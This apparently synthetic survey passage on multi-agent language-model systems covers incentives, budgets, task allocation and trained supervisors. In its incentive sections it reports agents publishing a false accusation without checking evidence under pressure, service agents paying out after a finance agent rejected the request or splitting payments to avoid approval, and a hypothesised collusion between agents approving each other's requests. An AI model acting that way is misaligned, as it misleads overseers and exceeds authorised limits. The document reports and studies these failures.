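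*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) tested whether agents can manage with less communication by having language models play successive stages of a supply chain. When the agents couldn't share information, replacing one of the agents further up the chain with a better model lowered that agent's costs but raised the chain's total cost. This pattern disappeared when the agents shared information, and the total was lowest when they also all had the better model.

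The paper interprets the result as self-interested behaviour, but isolation explains at least part of it, since sharing information was enough to remove the pattern. Even a cooperative agent can't take the costs to the rest of the chain into account if it can't see the rest of the chain. Saving on communication therefore did more harm than good here, and improving one agent made the results worse.

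### Deliberately opposed roles

The argument from checks has some support in practice. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a system built by their company, Isotopes AI, in which agents with common goals but opposing incentives plan, carry out and criticise work. The system caught more than 90% of errors before users saw them, with a modest loss of speed. That figure measures the whole arrangement, so some of the benefit may come from having another agent look at the work rather than from their opposing incentives.

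The critic's reward also has to be set carefully. Suppose the critic gains *b* for reporting a real fault and loses *c* for a false alarm. It does best by objecting whenever the probability of a fault is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). If there is no penalty for false alarms, it should object to everything, and the author will spend its time on faults that don't exist. A critic rewarded only for speed should approve everything.

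Ma and colleagues tested what happens when a reporting agent has power over the agent that reviews its report. In 480 runs, the reporter blamed a supplier for a service failure, although the company's records showed an internal cause. The reviewer could check those records before publishing an official explanation. Depending on the run, the reporter was an intern, a senior lawyer, an agent with no title, or an engineering vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating.

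The reviewer published the false accusation in 20.0% of the runs with the vice-president and 1.7% of those with the intern. It skipped the relevant evidence in 26 of 120 runs with the vice-president and 3 of 120 with the intern. Across all four versions, reviewers blamed the supplier in 2 of the 438 runs where they opened relevant evidence and in 37 of the 42 where they didn't. Reviewers chose whether to look, so these last figures don't prove that looking would have corrected every mistake.

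The reviewer had reasons not to check. Opening a restricted record used 20 of the 30 minutes available and was visible to management. When the reporter had power over the reviewer, opening it also raised a measure of the reviewer's career risk. A smaller experiment with 48 runs tested the reporter's title and power separately. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the title alone did not raise it. The sample was too small to be sure of the effect (*p* = 0.07), but the result is consistent with the larger experiment.

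The worst reviews were also the most efficient by the usual measures. Reviewers facing the vice-president finished in 36 minutes on average, compared with 43 or 44 in the other versions, and missed fewer deadlines. A company that rewarded reviewers for speed would therefore have encouraged the behaviour that let the false accusation through.

A reviewer with its own objective is a useful check only if the author can't influence its score. The two agents can also influence each other. Ma and colleagues describe a risk, which they did not test, that a procurement agent and a budget agent learn to approve each other's requests quickly while fully checking requests from other departments. Each would meet its target sooner, but neither would properly check the other, despite their opposed roles.

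### Changing the payoffs

One repair is to make each agent pay for the harm it does to the others. On the cluster, the company could charge a fee for each unit of use, deducting it from the agent's score. The fee that leads *n* self-interested agents to use 6 units in total is

6 − 6/*n*

This fee is 3 for two agents and 4.8 for five, equal to the amount that the other agents use at the best outcome. It changes the agents' scores but costs the company nothing, and the total payoff returns to 36. An approximate fee also helps. If the company added three agents but kept the fee for two, the five agents would use 7.5 units and earn the company 33.75, instead of the 20 they would earn without a fee.

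To set the right fee, the company has to know how much each agent's use harms the others. This is easy in the model but hard for the retailer, which would have to work out what a late order costs in lost sales and what early stock costs in cash. Judging both agents on profit may then be simpler, though each agent's own contribution would be harder to see.

Rewarding agents for helping has mixed effects. The information-sharing bonus that helped o3 so much in Yadav and colleagues' game raised GPT-5-mini's output by 75%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's output barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 5%. Some agents also began to send information that nobody had requested. They couldn't earn more by sending the same piece repeatedly, because the game cancelled duplicate transfers. A real system with a similar bonus would need a similar safeguard.

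Instructions may change behaviour even when payoffs stay the same. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents were better at preserving a shared resource when prompts appealed to a general norm, such as considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They also cite a finding that reasoning models free-ride more in games where each contribution benefits everyone. A company that relies on a prompt alone should therefore retest the prompt when it changes the model.

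### Budgets

A budget limits what agents can do without changing their objectives. If two agents on the cluster can use at most 3 units each, both use their full allowance and the company earns 36. But if the company adds three more agents with the same allowance, the limits have no effect, because five self-interested agents use only 2 units each anyway, and the company earns 20. A limit of 6 units on total use would still work.

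The customer-service agents had the same problem. Five agents, each with a $20 limit, could together pay a customer $100, although the company's limit was $40. Ma and colleagues changed the payment software to add up each customer's payments and refuse any that would take the total above $40. In 20 new runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents never exceeded the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol had been one of the two most careful models before this change, but the result should depend little on the model because the software blocks the payment.

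The repair did not stop agents from getting around other rules. When the finance agent rejected a request for compensation, another service agent sometimes made the payment anyway, under its own authority. These payments totaled less than $40.

A total budget also doesn't determine who should get the money. If the first two agents each pay $20, nothing remains for a more serious complaint later in the quarter. On a shared cluster, the same department could repeatedly claim the best slots even when others needed them more. Avoiding these problems requires a rule for dividing the budget or the slots, or someone to decide between competing claims.

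### A tie-breaking authority

The retailer could let a person or agent responsible for overall profit decide how much stock to order. The stock agent would still provide evidence about shortages and the cash-flow agent about costs, but neither could get its way by changing the other's paperwork. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues recommends that organisations agree in advance on how to settle disputes between them. Otherwise, each can insist that its own agent acted correctly and leave the damage unrepaired.

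Such an authority can settle only the disputes that reach it. The customer-service simulation included a finance agent instructed to reject requests by default, but it received only requests above $20. Asking for its approval took eight minutes, and every service agent except retention had a deadline of eight minutes or less. The agents could avoid the delay by paying $20 or less, just as the stock agent avoided the chief financial officer by placing orders of $9,999. It would be better to trigger approval by the running total across all the agents, and a rejection should apply to every agent that could make the same payment.

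## Allocating tasks in advance

In static allocation, the designer or a planning program decides which agent does which task before work starts, and nobody changes the assignments afterwards. A company can therefore test the assignments before relying on them, but they can only reflect what the designer knew at the time.

### Three meanings of "static"

Researchers call a system static for at least three reasons. It may have *fixed roles*, where the designer decides when building it which kinds of agent exist and what each may do. It may follow a *fixed plan*, where every task in a job is assigned to an agent before the job begins and stays with that agent to the end. Or it may use a *fixed team*, where the same agents in the same arrangement handle every query (a single request or question).

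A system can be static in one of these ways but not another. A help desk with a billing agent and a technical agent has fixed roles, but no fixed plan if a supervisor assigns complaints as they arrive. A system that picks new agents for each query has no fixed team, but it may keep to its plan once work has started.

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how such systems get their structure, which may be set before release, just before a run or during it. A system with a rule such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" is still static, because the designer wrote the rule in advance. A system that picks a team for each query counts as dynamic, even if the team never changes during the run. *DyFlow* (2025), which presents a system that revises its plans as it works, criticises some of these "dynamic" systems for failing to adapt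 their plans to what happens during a run.

### The assignment problem

The simplest version of static allocation has equal numbers of agents and tasks, and each agent takes one task. Let *cᵢⱼ* be the cost of giving task *j* to agent *i*, and let *xᵢⱼ* be 1 if the agent gets that task and 0 if not. The *assignment problem* is to minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ *cᵢⱼ* *xᵢⱼ*

while giving every agent exactly one task and every task exactly one agent. The left half of this table shows how many minutes each of three agents needs for each of three tasks.

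| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 1, reduced | Task 2, reduced | Task 3, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent C | 7 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An obvious method is to pick the agent-task pair with the shortest time, then repeat with the agents and tasks that remain. This *greedy* method gives task 1 to A, task 2 to B and task 3 to C, for a total of 14 minutes. The best assignment gives task 2 to A, task 1 to B and task 3 to C, for a total of 12 minutes. Agent A takes one minute longer, but this saves B three minutes.

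The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the best assignment. Every complete assignment uses exactly one number from each row and one from each column. Subtracting the same amount from every number in a row or column therefore lowers every assignment's total by that amount, so it doesn't change which assignment is best.

The algorithm first subtracts the smallest number in each row (1, 2 and 6) from that row, then subtracts the third column's smallest remaining number, 2, from that column. A and B now each have a zero only under task 1, which they can't both take. The algorithm then subtracts 1 from rows A and B and adds 1 to the first column, which gives A a second zero, under task 2. The right half of the table shows the result. Each agent can now take a different task at a reduced cost of zero, and since no number is negative, no other assignment can be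 cheaper. The changes lowered the total cost of every assignment by 12, so the best assignment costs 12.

Checking every possible assignment would mean calculating 6 totals for three agents but about 2.4 quintillion for twenty. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of agents, so doubling the team makes it take about eight times as long. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) solved problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on an ordinary computer of the time.

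They also note that the greedy method always achieves at least half of the best total when the table lists benefits. It has no such guarantee when the table lists values to be minimized, such as time. If B needed 500 minutes for task 2 and 900 for task 3, the greedy assignment would take 907 minutes in total, while the best assignment would still take 12.

A language model is a poor substitute for the algorithm. *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' answers with the algorithm's on tables of random costs. Larger models generally did better but cost more to run. Invalid answers included ones that gave two tasks to one agent, left out a task or made up a lower cost. A planning agent can avoid these mistakes by estimating the costs itself and passing them to an ordinary program that runs the algorithm.

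The designer also has to decide what to minimise. The 12-minute assignment has the least total work when each agent does one task, and it finishes in 8 minutes if the agents work at the same time, because C needs 8 minutes for task 3. Giving task 3 to A, task 1 to B and task 2 to C takes 14 minutes of work but finishes in 6. If one agent may do several tasks in a row, A can do all three in 9 minutes, which is 3 minutes less work than the 12-minute assignment but finishes one minute later.

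### Where allocation becomes hard

Letting agents do several tasks in a row turns the assignment problem into a scheduling problem, which is much harder. Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems by whether an agent can do several tasks at once, whether a task can require several agents, and whether the designer assigns only the current tasks or plans ahead. Only one of the eight resulting classes is easy to solve, and the other seven are NP-hard.

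| Agents and tasks | Assign current tasks only | Plan a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent does one task at a time, and each task needs one agent | Easy: the assignment problem | Hard: order each agent's tasks |
| Each agent does one task at a time, but some tasks need several agents | Hard: divide the agents into groups | Hard: form groups and schedule them |
| Some agents do several tasks at once, and each task needs one agent | Hard: divide the tasks into groups | Hard: form groups and schedule them |
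| Some agents do several tasks at once, and some tasks need several agents | Hard: choose groups that may overlap | Hard: choose overlapping groups and schedule them |

The number of options grows quickly. Three agents can divide and order ten tasks in about 240 million ways. In Yang and colleagues' simulated world, where coal required two agents and iron three, a planner would also have to decide which agents should work together. Ten agents can split into groups in 115,975 ways, before the planner assigns any tasks to the groups.

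These are worst cases, and good approximate methods exist for some of the classes. Gerkey and Matarić point to methods from airline crew scheduling that found high-quality groupings for problems with hundreds of rows or columns in tens of seconds on 1990s computers. They warn that nobody had yet shown how well such methods would work for robots.

Their classification also assumes that the tasks are independent. Korsah, Stentz and Dias (2013), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, extended it to tasks that affect one another, with four levels of dependence:

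- With *no dependencies*, an agent's cost for a task is the same whatever else happens, so a cost table is enough.
- With *in-schedule dependencies*, the cost depends on the agent's other tasks. A coding agent may finish a repair sooner if it has already read the relevant file for an earlier task.
- With *cross-schedule dependencies*, the cost depends on what other agents do. A tester has to wait for the builder, and the right hotel depends on which airport the flight agent chose.
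- With *complex dependencies*, there are several ways to break up the goal, and the designer has to choose the breakdown and the assignment together.

Even in-schedule dependencies can make the problem hard for a single agent. A delivery robot's travel time depends on the order of its stops, and finding the shortest route is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. Most projects that justify a team of language-model agents also have dependencies between agents, so their designers rarely have a cost table the Hungarian algorithm could use.

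### Teams with fixed roles

Early builders of language-model teams avoided the calculation by copying human organisations. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) gave five agents the roles of a software company. A product manager turns the user's request into a list of requirements, and an architect turns these into a design that lists the files, data structures and interfaces. A project manager divides the design into tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality engineer tests it.

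The agents hand over documents in set formats through a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the documents its role needs and starts only when it has them all. ChatDev, whose reviewers approved the faulty chess program, also gives its agents fixed roles, but they pass on work through conversation. Hong and colleagues chose documents because they expected conversation to distort information and fill up with small talk.

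MetaGPT's team and roles are fixed, but its project manager writes a new task list for each program. Running on GPT-4, it solved 85.9% of the problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of those in MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. These were the best results at the time, but they don't show how much the division into roles contributed. Early versions missed errors when agents reviewed code only by reading it. Letting the engineer run the code and try up to three repairs raised the MBPP score by 5.4 percentage points, and a single agent can also run and repair code.

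Later comparisons found only small gains from hand-designed teams on short problems. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six such teams on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The teams' average scores ranged from 75.0% to 80.7%, while the model alone scored 77.5%. The highest-scoring team, DyLAN, adjusts its agents to the task, so it is not purely fixed. A single agent that answered five times and chose its most common answer scored 78.9%, about as well as a typical team, and was much easier to design. The comparison left out MetaGPT and ChatDev, and it provides little evidence about large projects, where roles may matter more.

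Fixed roles also limit how a team can recover from mistakes. MetaGPT's engineer can repair its own code, so *DyFlow* slightly overstates the problem when it argues that systems like MetaGPT cannot revise their plans after a failure. But if the fault lies in the architect's design, the engineer's three attempts may all fail, and the sequence Hong and colleagues describe has no step that returns the work to the architect.

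### Choosing a team for each query

A fixed team of agents designed for hard questions spends as much effort on simple arithmetic as on advanced algebra. MaAS, a system by Zhang, Niu and colleagues, instead chooses a team for each query from an *agentic supernet*, their term for a set of possible teams. Each team has up to four layers, and each layer contains one or more methods, such as answering directly, using tools or holding a debate among several agents.

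MaAS uses a small network to read the query and score the methods available for the first layer. It adds methods in order of score until their combined score passes a threshold, then repeats the process for the next layer. One of the options is to stop, so an easy query may use only one or two layers. During training, MaAS makes a team more likely if it answered correctly and less likely if it was expensive.

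The main comparison is with AFlow, a program that searches for one good arrangement of model calls, or *workflow*, then uses it for every query in a benchmark. The figures below are all for GPT-4o mini.

| | Model alone | AFlow | MaAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on five benchmarks | 77.5% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy on MATH | 46.3% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| Cost of answering the MATH questions | Not given | $1.66 | $0.42 |
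| Cost of designing or training the system for MATH | None | $22.50 | $3.38 |
| Accuracy on GAIA | 4.7% | 8.0% | 20.7% |

On MATH, the difference in accuracy was only about three questions, but MaAS answered the full set for a quarter of the price. Leaving the cost penalty out of training raised the cost per question by about half and did not improve accuracy. The largest gain in accuracy was on GAIA, whose questions require tasks ranging from searching the web to reading files, so no single team suits them all. More recent systems build a team from scratch instead of choosing from a stock of methods. *OOPMAS* (2026), for example, generates new agents and a program to coordinate them for each query.

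Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, question whether generating a new workflow for each query is usually worth the effort. On four benchmarks, they compared ScoreFlow, which does this, with AFlow's single best workflow. AFlow's workflow did slightly better on one and 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points worse on the other three.

Wang and colleagues also found that, on three of the four benchmarks, five of AFlow's workflows together answered more queries correctly than ScoreFlow did, counting a query as correct if any of the five got it right. This gives the fixed workflows an unfair advantage, because a real user would have to pay for five answers and then work out which was right. The comparison with a single workflow is fairer, and it suggests that ScoreFlow gained little by tailoring its workflows.

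The two papers are compatible, because each of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks contains one kind of problem, while GAIA mixes several. Yue and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey that a fixed design is often enough when the work is repetitive, the designer has a limited set of components to combine, and there is a reliable test for telling good designs from bad ones. Processing thousands of similar invoices probably meets these conditions, while the work of a general research assistant probably doesn't.

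### Predictability and its limits

A designer can test a fixed arrangement on hundreds of past cases before releasing it. Yue and colleagues add that fixed designs are easier to inspect, restrict and compare on an equal budget. An auditor can compare the record of a run with the plan to see which agent departed from it. The agents also don't need to exchange messages about who should do what, although they may still need to discuss the work itself.

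Agents following a fixed plan can still give different answers from one run to the next. When Wang and colleagues ran the same AFlow workflow five times on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, it averaged 90.0% per run but got 92.5% of the questions right in at least one run. It therefore got some questions right in one run and wrong in another.

The plan also depends on estimates, which Gerkey and Matarić say will always be inexact. In the cost table, the next-best assignment takes 14 minutes, so the 12-minute assignment stays the best as long as the errors in the estimates total less than 2 minutes. Suppose A really needs 7 minutes for task 2 instead of 2. The plan then takes 17 minutes of work, 3 more than the best alternative. The loss is smaller than the 5-minute error because the plan was originally 2 minutes shorter than that alternative.

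Designers can improve their estimates by measuring the agents beforehand. Amayuelas and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet plan the work of one to three weaker models in a cooking game. The planner had trouble working out which workers were good at what, even though it could update its plan during the game. When the researchers told it how often each model's actions had succeeded in earlier games, the teams completed more orders per dollar, especially those with weak workers.

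Better estimates don't help if an agent stops working. If B crashes before starting, the 12-minute plan leaves task 1 undone, even though A could finish both tasks 1 and 2 in 3 minutes, while C is still working on task 3. The risk grows with team size. If each of ten agents independently has a 5% chance of failing, a plan that needs all ten succeeds only 60% of the time.

The designer can keep a fixed plan and reduce this risk by assigning two agents to every task. This raises the chance that every task gets done to 97.5% but about doubles the cost. However, copies of one language model may fail on the same task for the same reason, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

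It takes less work to keep the plan but allow exceptions. *MATE-BT* (2026), a system for controlling teams of different robots, reserves some tasks in advance for particular types of robot. If no robot of the right type remains, the system opens the task to other types, and a program matches robots to tasks according to each task's importance and each robot's ability.

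## Allocating tasks through a supervisor as work proceeds

When agent B crashed in the three-agent example, its task stayed undone even though agent A had time to do it. A supervisor assigns tasks while the work is going on, so if it had noticed the crash, it could have given the task to A.

### The supervisor's loop

Suppose a company asks a supervisor why its website has become slow. The supervisor first divides the question into tasks, such as reading the server logs, timing the database and checking recent changes to the code. It can plan the whole investigation at the start or only the next stage. In *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor plans one stage at a time. It sets an intermediate goal, lists the tasks for that goal and notes which ones need the results of others. Tasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel, and the supervisor sets the next goal once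 it has seen the results.

For each task, the supervisor decides whether to create a worker. Looking at one log file may take less time than explaining the job to another agent. Some designs remove this choice. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe a supervisor that does none of the work itself and has only two possible actions:

Delegate(*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*) or Finish(*y*)

The instruction *I* states what the worker must achieve and what counts as success. The context *C* contains the information the worker needs, *T* is its set of tools, *M* is the model it runs on, and *y* is the final answer to the user.

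The worker's brief consists of the instruction and the context. For the database task, the instruction might be to find the ten slowest queries, and the context might include the date the slowdown began. If the worker's tool can only read the database, the worker can't damage it. A cheap model may be good enough for reading logs.

The supervisor or the designer also sets a budget. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports a test on BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, in which the supervisor could take up to 15 steps and each worker up to 100. With so few steps, the supervisor had to delegate most of the searching.

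A worker in Ruan and colleagues' system returns a short summary, any files or references it produced, and the error messages if it failed. The supervisor then revises its plan. For example, if the logs show the website slowed just after a code change, the supervisor can drop the database task and send a worker to examine the change.

Finally, the supervisor has to decide when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trains this decision. Some systems train it indirectly by making "finish" one of the actions the supervisor can choose. A supervisor that decides badly may submit a weak answer or keep assigning unnecessary work after it has a good one.

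### What a supervisor gains by waiting

Suppose two workers have four tasks, and nobody knows beforehand how long each will take. The tasks turn out to take 8, 4, 2 and 2 hours. A designer who gives each worker two tasks in advance may give the 8-hour and 4-hour tasks to the same worker. That worker finishes after 12 hours, while the other has nothing to do after hour 4.

A supervisor could instead hand out the tasks in the same order, giving each worker a new one when it finishes the previous one. One worker would do the 8-hour task while the other did the remaining three, and both would finish after 8 hours.

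Each handoff also takes time, because the worker has to read a brief and find the relevant files. Let this cost be *c* hours. Under the fixed plan, each worker receives both its tasks in one handoff, so the work takes 12 + *c* hours. Under the supervisor, one worker needs three handoffs and finishes after 8 + 3*c* hours. The supervisor is faster only if

8 + 3*c* < 12 + *c*

which means that *c* must be under 2 hours. With half-hour handoffs, the supervisor's team takes 9.5 hours and the fixed plan 12.5.

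The 12-hour plan was unlucky. If the designer had paired the 8-hour task with a 2-hour task, the work would have taken 10 hours. A designer who knew all the times could have given one worker the 8-hour task and the other worker the rest, finishing in 8 hours with one handoff per worker. A supervisor is therefore most useful when task times are hard to predict.

The supervisor's team can also take 12 hours, if the tasks come up in the order 4, 2, 2, 8. Its average over all possible orders, ignoring handoffs, is 9.3 hours, compared with 10.7 for a fixed plan that pairs the tasks at random. With two workers and independent tasks, the supervisor's method never takes more than one and a half times the shortest possible time, because neither worker sits idle while a task is waiting. Starting with the tasks that look longest makes a bad result less likely.

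### Training a supervisor while its workers stay fixed

Most supervisors follow a human-written prompt, but developers have begun to train them. Zarov and colleagues trained every agent in Avalon-M1 on a single reward. The Kimi Team trained only the supervisor and used fixed earlier versions of the model as workers. The supervisor therefore uses workers' reports as it would search results, as input that training does not alter.

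*Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for freezing the workers. The developer doesn't have to work out how much credit each worker deserves, and training is more stable when the workers don't change at the same time as the supervisor. To save computation, the team started with small workers and moved to larger ones later.

The supervisor's reward is

*r* = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(result)

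The last term measures the quality of the answer. The parallel term rewards the supervisor for creating workers, to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the supervisor reverts to using one agent for everything. An untrained supervisor is likely to delegate badly at first, so a reward for results alone could teach it to stop delegating before it learns to do so well.

A bonus for creating workers can cause a different fault, *spurious parallelism*, in which the supervisor creates many workers without dividing the task usefully. The finish term counters this by rewarding completed sub-tasks. A supervisor could still collect both bonuses by assigning trivial sub-tasks, so the Kimi Team reduced *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training. By the end, the supervisor was rewarded only for the result.

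They also limited the supervisor by *critical steps*, which measure how long the work takes when workers act at the same time. For each stage of the work, the measure adds the supervisor's own steps to those of the slowest worker:

critical steps = Σ (supervisor's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

If the four tasks in the earlier example took 8, 4, 2 and 2 steps, a supervisor that spent one step assigning them all to separate workers would use 1 + 8 = 9 critical steps. Two workers would also need 9 if one of them did the three shorter tasks, so the extra workers would save no steps. Splitting the longest task into two tasks of 4 steps and giving every task its own worker would reduce the total to 5.

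The training tasks included wide searches and large collections of documents that one agent could hardly get through within its step limit. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, but the supervisor did so more and more as training went on.

| Benchmark | One Kimi K2.5 agent | Kimi K2.5 with workers |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts into a table) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
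| Moonshot AI's own tests of large jobs | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given level of quality three to four and a half times as fast as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a single agent that threw away its history whenever it grew too long scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the team. Much of the team's large gain on that benchmark therefore seems to come from getting around the limits of one context window. The table also compares a trained team with one agent, so it doesn't measure how much the supervisor's training added. When Wu and colleagues trained only the lead agent of their research team, its accuracy went down.

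### Giving credit to single decisions

Even when the workers are frozen, a developer has to work out which of the supervisor's many decisions led to a good result. Liu and colleagues replay the work from a single decision, much as *The Trace Is the State* proposes, and compare the results of different choices. Because the alternatives share the same history, comparing them shows the effect of that decision more clearly than comparing two unrelated runs would.

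They reward a decision for good results, low cost relative to its alternatives, and a plan that the software can carry out. To allow for luck, the reward for results is based on how many of the *n* runs that followed the decision succeeded. If *k* succeeded, the reward is the estimated probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision that failed in all *n* runs. One success in one run earns 0.83, and four in four earn 0.996. Two successes in four runs earn 0.92, more than one in one, even though the success rate is lower, because the formula measures how much evidence there is that a decision can work rather than how often it does.

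On seven benchmarks, the trained supervisor beat the strongest competing method by 0.7 to 3.8 points. It could also direct workers added after training.

Simpler methods can also help. Ruan and colleagues trained a supervisor to imitate good examples of delegation, which improved its score on GAIA, the mixed set of assistant tasks, by 11.51%. In a separate experiment, they kept the model unchanged and repeatedly revised its prompt based on its results and costs. This raised the GAIA score by 3.03% and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

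### A supervisor that picks one agent at a time

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a supervisor, likened to a puppeteer, that looks at the work so far and picks one agent to act at each step. The agents differ in their models, tools and ways of working. For example, one breaks problems down, while another criticises an answer. The process ends when the supervisor picks an agent that terminates it, or when the budget runs out.

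The supervisor earns up to 1 point for the quality of the answer and pays for every step. The cost of step *t* is

*Cₜ* = *F* × log(1 + *t*/*φ*)

where *F* reflects the computing power used and *φ* is the maximum number of steps. If *F* stays the same and the limit is four steps, the fourth step costs about three times as much as the first. The supervisor therefore has a growing reason to stop.

Dang and colleagues tested the method both with agents running on a mix of small models and with agents all running on one, Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below are percentages.

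| Task | Varied models, before training | Varied models, after training | One model, before training | One model, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult arithmetic | 56.0 | 54.0 | 24.7 | 48.0 |
| Questions from many subjects | 57.0 | 63.0 | 45.0 | 52.0 |
| Building software | 66.5 | 62.7 | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Writing with required concepts | 71.4 | 73.3 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
| Average | 62.7 | 63.2 | 50.7 | 61.5 |

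Training the supervisor raised the average score by almost 11 points when all the agents used one model. When the models varied, training raised the average by only half a point, and two of the four scores fell. Giving the untrained supervisor a variety of models to choose from raised the average by 12 points, slightly more than training did with a single model. A developer with limited money might do better to give the supervisor a wider choice of models before paying to train it.

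The best competing system built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 53.6%. The comparison favours the puppeteer because its supervisor started from a model with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as its workers had. Picking one agent at a time also gives up the time savings the Kimi Team wanted.

### Planning the work or dictating every action

A supervisor can tell workers what to achieve or choose each of their actions. Amayuelas and colleagues compared three arrangements in a cooking game where agents fetch ingredients, use kitchen tools and deliver dishes before orders expire. In the first, one strong model chose every action for every agent. In the second, it wrote a plan whenever an order arrived, expired or was completed, and weaker models chose their own actions. In the third, the weaker models worked without a supervisor.

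The table shows the results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the supervisor and Llama 3.1 70B as the weaker model.

| | Orders, one agent | Orders, six agents | Cost, one agent | Cost, six agents | Orders per dollar, six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor dictates every action | 26 | 98 | $17.50 | $27.10 | 3.6 |
| Supervisor plans, workers act | 21 | 77 | $5.10 | $15.90 | 4.8 |
| No supervisor | 14 | 40 | $3.70 | $26.00 | 1.5 |

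The dictating supervisor completed the most orders, while the planner completed more per dollar. The planner's cost advantage shrank as the team grew, because most of the dictating supervisor's cost was already present with one agent. Going from one agent to six added $9.60 and 72 completed orders with the dictating supervisor, compared with $10.80 and 56 orders with the planner.

The result also depended on the supervisor's model. When GPT-4o dictated, its team completed 48 orders with four agents, 34 with five and 40 with six. When it planned for Llama workers instead, the larger teams completed more orders, 48 with five agents and 42 with six. Agents that followed GPT-4o's plans spent less of their time idle than agents that waited for its commands.

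When Amayuelas and colleagues put teams under central control, they also had a stronger model choose the actions. Claude's 98 orders may be due mainly to Claude cooking better than Llama, with central control adding little. A version in which Claude agents followed a Claude plan would have separated the two explanations.

### How well models supervise

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested supervision more directly. Each supervisor could not use tools or answer the question itself, and the software hid part of the task from it. It had to create workers, give each one a role, model, tools and context, and combine their results. The 400 test cases cover eight kinds of task, including downloading sets of files, finding the cause of a computer failure and writing long surveys. All supervisors chose their workers' models from the same pool.

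The table shows some of the scores, with one of the pool's models working alone for comparison.

| Model | Average of eight tasks | Downloading files | Finding causes of failures | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as supervisor | 50.5 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as supervisor | 43.5 | 61.5 | 5.5 | 31.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as supervisor | 33.1 | 34.3 | 2.0 | 19.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 as supervisor | 32.8 | 36.5 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
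| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 23.8 | 40.1 | 3.2 | 7.0 |

Supervising usually helped. Haiku's average was nine points higher when it directed other agents than when it worked alone, but it did better alone at downloading files and finding causes. A supervisor that can do the work itself should therefore not always delegate. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may well score higher, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the total scores.

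Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten supervisors despite its special training. It came second at finding causes and at a treasure hunt that required two kinds of worker, so the training may have helped with some jobs. But in SwarmBench it had unfamiliar workers and couldn't search for itself, and its skill seems to have carried over poorly to those conditions.

Kimi K2.5 also ran more workers at once than any other supervisor, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time through parallel work with a moderate number. Parallel workers save little time if they repeat each other's searches or if the others have to wait for one worker to finish a long task.

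Gao and colleagues had a language model grade how well each supervisor divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. Supervisors were worst at combining results on average, and weaker models did especially badly at it. This fits the results from CooperBench, where agents built parts that did not work together. Adding lessons from earlier runs to the supervisor's prompt improved performance on several of Gao and colleagues' tasks.

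### Ten thousand agents on one problem

It is unclear whether a supervisor was involved in the largest published example. In September 2026, agents built on an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid that starts out smooth, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

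According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other. It asked some groups to prove that a fluid's flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Separate groups worked on other Millennium problems. About 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in some 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution as a starting point.

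The staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. The staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It succeeded 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

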